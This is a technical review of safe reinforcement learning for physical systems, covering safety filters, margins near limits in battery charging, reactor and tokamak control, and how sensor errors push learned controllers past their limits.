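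Unlike a statistical back-off based on the standard deviation, the method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve, but it does assume that the next error will resemble past ones. That assumption fails if a robot drives from carpet onto ice, so Kwon and colleagues keep adjusting the bound to recent errors. Their model also uses the robot's recent movements to estimate the effects of hidden properties such as friction and mass.

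Near a hazard, the filter samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and calculates a safety score:

predicted distance to the hazard − 2LΓ

L limits how quickly the safety measure can change with the positions, and is 1 for an ordinary distance. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the predictions for both the robot and its surroundings. With Γ = 5 cm, the filter requires a margin of 10 cm. If the robot reaches an unfamiliar surface and Γ rises to 20 cm, the margin grows to 40 cm. It shrinks again as the predictions improve.

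The filter then picks at random among the safe actions with the highest scores, so it can replace a safe action with a more cautious one, which a perfect filter would never do. This may add more margin than is needed to cover the model's errors.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most:

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where ε allows for steps at which the filter can't find a safe action. Even with ε = 0, the bound at δ = 2% is 20 violations in 1,000 steps. That is close to the usual benchmark limit of 25 and far from a hard constraint.

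The tests covered eight *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, with gravity, friction, mass and other properties changing between runs. The full method combined the filter with training the policy to avoid actions with high future costs. It generally had fewer violations than existing methods at a competitive reward, even though those methods received the hidden properties as input. It also did well when the properties went beyond the training range. Using only the filter or only the training change was less effective. The safety check was active 7% to 29% of the time, depending on the task, and runs took about 5% to 45% longer.

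### Restricting only motion towards the limit

A filter can also slow the machine down near a limit. ATACOM, a filter for robots with a known model, reduces motion towards a limit as the remaining distance x shrinks. In the simplest case, the action is just the speed towards or away from a single limit. If the filter uses direction vectors of length 1, it lets through this share of the proposed speed:

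w / √(1 + w²),  where w = e^(βx) − 1

The designer chooses β. A lower value starts the slowdown further from the limit and so gives a wider margin.

| Distance to the limit | Speed let through at β = 4 | Speed let through at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 10% |

The original ATACOM applies the same reduction to motion away from the limit. At β = 1 and a distance of 0.1, a retreating robot keeps only 10% of its speed, so it stays longer where the risk is highest.

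*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this side effect. Its version first compensates for any drift towards a limit, such as that caused by gravity. It then ignores any limit that the proposed action would not bring the robot closer to. With an exact model, this keeps the original safety guarantee, because it frees only motion that was already safe.

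Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions on a quadrotor and on robot arms playing air hockey, all in simulation, with 15 seeds each. The directional version learned faster and generally reached better final performance. Both versions had close to zero violations, and the directional version had about as many as the original or fewer, except early in training. When the researchers varied β, the directional version lost less performance at wider margins than the original did. Part of the performance loss that seemed to come from the margin itself therefore came from how the original filter enforced it.

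In the hardest air hockey task, the arm hit the puck faster and scored more often, but the faster motion sometimes made it slightly exceed a limit because the filter's model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller. A designer could compensate by lowering β, but the arm would then move somewhat more slowly near the limits.

### What happens when the filter is switched off

In a filtered task, a policy earns the same reward for proposing a safe action as for proposing an unsafe one that the filter turns into that safe action. Under the theorem of Oh and colleagues, a policy can therefore be optimal even if every action it proposes would cause a crash, as long as the filter always turns the proposal into the best safe action.

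Some policies need fewer corrections from the filter as training goes on. Dalal and colleagues saw this in recordings of the spaceship. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) relies on this effect and uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps the filter on and leaves safety out of the policy's reward. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy may come to depend on its filter, but considers this harmless if the filter is never removed.

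Sometimes there is a good reason to remove the filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies teams of robots whose shared filter needs every robot's position and proposed action. For 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the available time, while a policy without the filter takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. Robots trained using soft actor-critic with the filter on collided in 98% of runs after it was switched off.

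They give two causes. The critic overvalued dangerous proposals because the filter always corrected them, a problem called action aliasing. The filter also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of escaping them.

One remedy is to train on the actions that robots carried out instead of the ones the policy proposed. The policy also learns to imitate the filter's responses to artificially generated near-collisions, so no robot has to enter these dangerous states.

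The imitation isn't exact, so the policy needs a margin to absorb its errors. The filter limits the speed of approach to αh, where h is the distance to a boundary drawn a margin ρ outside the obstacle. Suppose the policy exceeds this speed by at most ν. For robots that control their speed directly, each step of length Δt then satisfies:

next h ≥ (1 − αΔt) h − Δt ν

A robot that starts outside the boundary can never go more than ν/α past it, so it can't collide if ν is below αρ. With α = 2 per second and a margin ρ of 10 cm, the policy may approach up to 0.2 m/s too fast. Halving the margin would halve the permitted error.

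Gadipudi and colleagues compared their policies with CBF-RL, an earlier method for single robots. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combine a filter during training with a reward for proposing safe actions, because they expect that a policy trained with the filter alone may never learn the limit. The table shows the results for three robots among four obstacles with the filter removed.

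| Control and sensing | New method | CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, full view | Collisions in 7.3% of runs, 99.7% of goals reached | 20.7%, 0.2% |
| Speed, nearby objects only | 0%, 95.4% | 4.7%, 0% |
| Acceleration, full view | 8.3%, 98.9% | 67.3%, 12.4% |
| Acceleration, nearby objects only | 0%, 93.4% | 44.0%, 11.4% |

With a single robot, CBF-RL collided in at most 4% of runs and reached at least 97% of its goals, so its poor results here may be due to the difficulty of coordinating several robots. The new policies that sensed only nearby objects had no collisions in 1,800 runs across six settings. If the collision rate is the same in all six, it could still be as high as about 0.17%, or one collision in 600 runs.

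## How close to their limits do learned controllers run on physical systems?

In simulated battery charging, learned controllers have kept peak voltage between about 0.001 and 0.24 volts below the limit. The controller with the smallest margin was designed only to charge quickly, while the one with the largest was also designed to preserve battery life. On a real fusion device, a learned model helped operators avoid a dangerous instability in half of the test runs, but that count doesn't measure how close the stable runs came to it.

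### Why the fastest safe charge follows the voltage limit

A charger controls the current. More current fills the battery sooner but also raises its voltage, and too high a voltage ages the battery and can destroy it. Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, describe the voltage with a simple circuit model:

V = V_rest + V₁ + V₂ + I R₀

V_rest is the battery's voltage at rest, which rises as the battery fills. I is the current, and R₀ is the resistance that takes effect immediately. V₁ and V₂ build up over seconds and minutes while current flows.

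A charger that is below the voltage limit and can supply more current could finish sooner by doing so. The fastest safe charge therefore reaches the voltage limit early and stays there, with the current falling as V_rest rises.

A voltage margin slows down most of the charge. In Kandel and Moura's battery, the resistances add up to 0.04 Ω. Half of that acts within about half a minute and the rest builds up over more than 20 minutes, so holding the voltage 10 mV lower reduces the current by 0.25 to 0.5 A. The average current in their tests was about 12 A, so the charge takes about 2% to 4% longer.

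Standard chargers similarly apply a fixed current until the battery reaches a set voltage, then hold that voltage while the current falls. According to *From state estimation to active intelligence*, an article on battery management, this method remains attractive because it is simple, robust and certifiable, but it ignores differences in age, temperature and recent use. The most vulnerable cell in a pack also determines the safe current, according to the article. For example, if every cell carries 12 A and one has 0.01 Ω more resistance than the rest, its voltage is 0.12 V higher, so it can be over the limit while the average cell is 0.1 V below it.

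Temperature can also be a binding constraint. Park, Pozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fast Charging Control Strategy for Li-ion Batteries*, trained a charging controller in simulation with limits of 4.2 V and 47 °C. The controller lost 0.1 units of reward per time step, plus 100 per volt over the voltage limit and 5 per degree over the temperature limit. Exceeding the voltage limit by 1 mV for one step therefore reduced the reward as much as charging for one extra step.

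The trained policy held the current constant, then the temperature, then the voltage, and charged the battery from 30% to 80% in about 40 minutes. During training, the largest violations shrank towards zero, and the policy ended up on the boundary. Nothing in the reward favoured stopping short of the boundary. Park and colleagues plot the violations but don't state the remaining distance to the limits.

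### A margin that shrinks to a millivolt

Kandel and Moura's controller learns a neural network model of the battery while charging it and plans up to eight seconds ahead, instead of using a trained policy. At the start, the model is random and the controller has only a first current that is known to be safe.

To allow for the model's errors, the controller subtracts an offset from the 3.6 V limit. It recalculates this offset every second from all its past prediction errors, so it starts large and shrinks as the model improves. The designers set the accepted risk at 2.5%, and the method calculated the offset to match.

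They simulated ten charges from 20% to 80% with the offset and ten without it. The voltage was over the limit in 0.68% of time steps with the offset and 12.2% without. Charging took 7.36 minutes with the offset, against an average of 6.90 minutes for the nine runs without it that reached 80% in time. The difference is almost 7%. (The paper gives about 4%, apparently because its average counts the unfinished run at the time limit.)

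In the three runs without violations, the voltage peaked about 1 mV below the limit. By the estimate above, a constant 1 mV margin would add less than 0.5% to the charging time. Most of the 7% therefore probably comes from the larger offsets early in the charge and from the time the other runs saved by breaking the limit.

The offset made violations rarer, but the highest peak in any run was 3.77 V both with and without it.

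### Margins from an uncertain model

In *Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Optimization of Battery Fast-Charging Protocols*, Chowdhury, Al-Wahaibi and Lu (2024) put a safety layer behind a policy trained with TD3. The layer reduces the current until the predicted temperature and voltage for the next step, each plus κ standard deviations, are within their limits. The margin therefore depends on κ, which the designer chooses, and on the model's uncertainty. The limits were 4.3 V and 45 °C, and each simulated charge went from 10% to 80%.

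Without the safety layer, the policy charged the battery in 16.8 minutes but broke the limits in almost every training run. Charging took 18.8 minutes with the layer and 22 minutes with an adaptive version of it. Both versions kept the policy within the limits once active.

Comparing the two safe chargers is a better way to judge how much charging time safety adds than using the 16.8 minutes as a baseline, since the policy overheated the battery to charge that fast. At a constant room temperature, the two chargers' models predicted the battery's behavior about equally well, but the adaptive version took 17% longer. The limits didn't require that extra time, because the other charger met them without it. Chowdhury and colleagues show the peak temperatures and voltages only in plots, so it is hard to compare the size of each margin with the charging time it added.

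### Far from one limit and past another

Yuan, Li and Zou (2026), in *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging*, trained a charger to balance speed against the battery's lifetime. Their simulated battery had a hard limit of 4.5 V. They added a lower, soft limit that changes as the battery ages, and penalised the policy for exceeding it. They also penalised high currents, rapid ageing and abrupt changes in current.

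They then removed one part of the reward at a time. The table shows averages over three training runs for charges from 20% to 80%. Battery life is the number of full charges the battery delivers before it loses 20% of its capacity.

| Reward | Peak voltage | Distance from 4.5 V | Charging time | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.26 V | 0.24 V | 26.9 min | 1,037 |
| Without the soft voltage limit | 4.29 V | 0.21 V | 26.5 min | 1,011 |
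| Without the ageing terms | 4.26 V | 0.24 V | 22.3 min | 913 |

The engineers set this margin through the reward rather than the hard limit, but the soft voltage limit accounts for little of it. Removing the soft limit raised the peak voltage by only 0.03 V and shortened charging by less than half a minute, well within the variation between training runs.

The ageing terms had a much larger effect on charging. Removing them cut the charging time by 17% and the battery's life by 12% but barely changed the peak voltage. The third policy is as conservative as the first when measured by distance from 4.5 V, even though it wears the battery out sooner.

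The battery also has an internal threshold that can't be read from the terminal voltage. It applies to the anode overpotential, a voltage at the negative electrode that commercial batteries have no sensor for. When the overpotential falls below about zero, metallic lithium is likely to form on the electrode. This plating ages the battery and can become dangerous. The policy with the complete reward stayed 0.24 V inside the hard limit but let the overpotential fall to −0.12 V, which is 0.12 V past the plating threshold. Yuan and colleagues accept some plating in exchange for fast charging.

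A fixed charging schedule achieved most of the gain in battery life without any training. Batteries lasted 902 full charges at 26.2 minutes each with standard charging, and 1,074 at 26.9 minutes with a fixed schedule of three current levels. One version of the trained charger averaged 1,018 charges at 26.4 minutes over five training runs. Another version had the best single result in the main comparison, with 1,096 charges at 26.0 minutes.

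These results all come from simulated batteries. *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control* (Chan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to choose charging currents and also leaves tests on real cells to later work. A Chalmers University news release about a similar controller, *AI extends EV battery lifetime by nearly 23 percent*, lists tests on physical batteries as the next step. *Reinforcement Learning for Health-Aware Charging Regulation in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) reports experimental findings of rapid charging with less ageing, but its summary doesn't include how close the battery came to a limit. Wording can also hide violations. *Balancing SoC in Battery Cells using Safe Action Perturbations* (2025) reports "minimal violations" for its charger, which doesn't mean there were none.

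### A reactor at its temperature limits

Nuclear plants usually run at constant power. If they follow demand instead, their temperatures swing, and repeated swings can make components fail. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to set the power of a simulated 320 MW reactor cooled by molten salt. The policy had to match demand while keeping one temperature above a minimum and another below a maximum.

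Training adjusted a Lagrange multiplier for each limit. Sun and colleagues let the multipliers rise but never fall, to prevent oscillations. The table compares this method with training that used fixed weights on violations. The score is the reward for matching demand minus the violations.

| Weight on violations | Share of time outside the limits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.15% | −252 |
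| 0.1 | 37% | −1,600 |
| 0.2 | 9.2% | −746 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −262 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273 |

The training method made this policy operate almost at the limit. In the plotted runs, the plant matched demand until a temperature reached its limit, then held that temperature close to the limit and returned to matching demand when it could. Because the score combines performance with violations, it doesn't show how much the temperature limits reduced load-following. Sun and colleagues report the average size of the violations but not how far the temperatures stayed from their limits the rest of the time.

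The method is meant to satisfy a chance constraint by limiting the expected number of steps with a violation. A run has 2,250 steps, so a violation rate of 0.15% is about three steps per run. That average doesn't show that most runs have no violations.

### Plasma tests on a real tokamak

A tokamak holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. If the plasma develops a tearing instability, magnetic islands form, heat escapes and the plasma may collapse. Operators want high pressure because it improves performance, but the plasma develops this instability in many high-pressure runs.

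*Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) describes a test on DIII-D, a tokamak run by General Atomics. The researchers recreated an earlier high-performance run in which the plasma had developed a tearing instability. They then used a learned model to propose a different heating pattern for each new run, keeping all other settings the same. The method searches for heating patterns between runs, so it isn't a policy that reacts during a run.

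Four of the eight runs stayed stable, compared with 14 of 61 earlier runs (23%) with very similar settings. At that earlier rate, four or more of eight runs would stay stable about 9% of the time, so the improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The average time before tearing also rose from 2.4 to 3.3 seconds. Neither the share of stable runs nor the average time measures how far the stable plasmas were from tearing.

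*Attention-aware convolutional neural networks for identification of magnetic islands* (2024) cites a 2024 study in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning avoided tearing instabilities in the DIII-D tokamak.

### When the machine differs from the simulator

A policy trained to run at a limit depends on the simulator placing that limit correctly. Park and colleagues tested this by increasing the resistance and heat generation of their simulated battery, as ageing would. The policy trained on the fresh battery immediately broke the limits, and its score fell from about −5 to −82. Further training on the aged battery raised the score to −8, but charging then took 70 minutes instead of 45.

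The extra 25 minutes of charging are mostly due to the battery's age, since the policy was retrained to charge as fast as the limits allowed. A fixed margin large enough for the aged battery would have slowed every charge from the first day. Retraining avoids this slowdown, but the policy breaks the limits while it adapts.

Chowdhury and colleagues raised the room temperature in their simulation from 10 °C to 36 °C while the battery aged. The safety layer with a fixed model then let the battery exceed 45 °C. The layer's margin came from the model's uncertainty, which depended only on the battery's temperature and the last two currents. Room temperature wasn't one of these inputs, so a hotter room could make the predictions wrong without increasing the margin.

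The adaptive layer uses the latest prediction errors to adjust its predictions. It kept the battery within both limits but slowed charging. A standard charger, tuned to stay within the limits in the same heat, never reached 80% charge.

Sun and colleagues trained their policy on a simplified reactor model because a single run of the more detailed simulator takes days. They also capped how quickly the policy could change the power. When they moved the policy to the detailed simulator, it matched demand well until a temperature approached its limit. The policy then began to oscillate, which destabilised other parts of the plant.

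They suspect that the simplified model had learned only from smooth changes in demand, not from the abrupt corrections a policy makes at a limit. In the detailed simulator, a sharp correction can change the reactor's power exponentially. The simplified model was therefore least reliable during corrections at a limit, when its accuracy mattered most. A larger temperature margin might have allowed earlier and gentler corrections, but they didn't test one.

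### When the sensors are wrong

A policy can also cross a limit because it acts on a false sensor reading. Suppose a car holds 19.9 m/s under a limit of 20 m/s, and its speedometer starts to read 0.2 m/s too low. The car speeds up to 20.1 m/s and stays there, so the number of time steps it spends above the limit rises from 0 to 1,000 per drive. It also covers 1% more distance, so an engineer who monitors only performance would see an improvement.

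Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the best policies are inherently vulnerable. They use up their cost limit, so a small error can push them over it. Errors that raise the reward are especially dangerous. If false readings make the best allowed policy earn more reward than before, its new behaviour must break the limit, because otherwise the original policy wouldn't have been the best.

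They also bound the extra expected cost from a single false reading:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε( pC + γC/(1 − γ) )

L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the reading, ε is the largest error, and C is the highest cost of one step. The remaining term, p, is the highest probability that any action leads directly to an unsafe state. Liu and colleagues treat p as a reason to keep a safe distance from such states. But with γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the bracket equals p + 99, so distance can change the bound by at most 1%. The formula is a better reason to use policies that respond smoothly to their sensors.

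The experiments give stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots to run fast under a speed limit or to circle inside a boundary. They then used a program to alter the robots' readings, within a small range, to raise either the reward or the cost as much as possible. They also trained robust policies on readings altered to raise the cost. The table gives the higher of the two average costs, one for each kind of alteration.

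| Task | Ordinary policy, correct readings | Ordinary policy, false readings | Robust policy, false readings | Reward lost by robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car running | 0.2 | 184 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Drone running | 0 | 79 | 13 | 24% |
| Four-legged robot running | 1.3 | 121 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Car circling | 1.3 | 89 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Drone circling | 4.6 | 24 | 11 | 56% |
| Four-legged robot circling | 4.5 | 81 | 9.0 | 35% |

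(The last column compares rewards with correct readings.)

Under targeted errors, the car's cost rose from 0.2 to 184 and its reward rose by 11%. Training with random errors left the cost under targeted errors at 184. The robust policies were much safer, but in the circling tasks they lost more than a third of the reward. Liu and colleagues report costs and rewards but not speeds or distances, so the robust policies' safety margins are unknown.

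Real sensor errors are rarely the worst possible at every step, so a designer who expects ordinary errors may be able to use a smaller safety margin.

Smoothing noisy estimates can also help. Yuan and colleagues added random errors of 2% to the estimate of battery health that their charger uses. A simpler version of the charger then gave 679 full charges, 25% fewer than standard charging. When they smoothed the estimate with a running average and retrained the charger, it gave 1,017, and each charge still took about 25 minutes.
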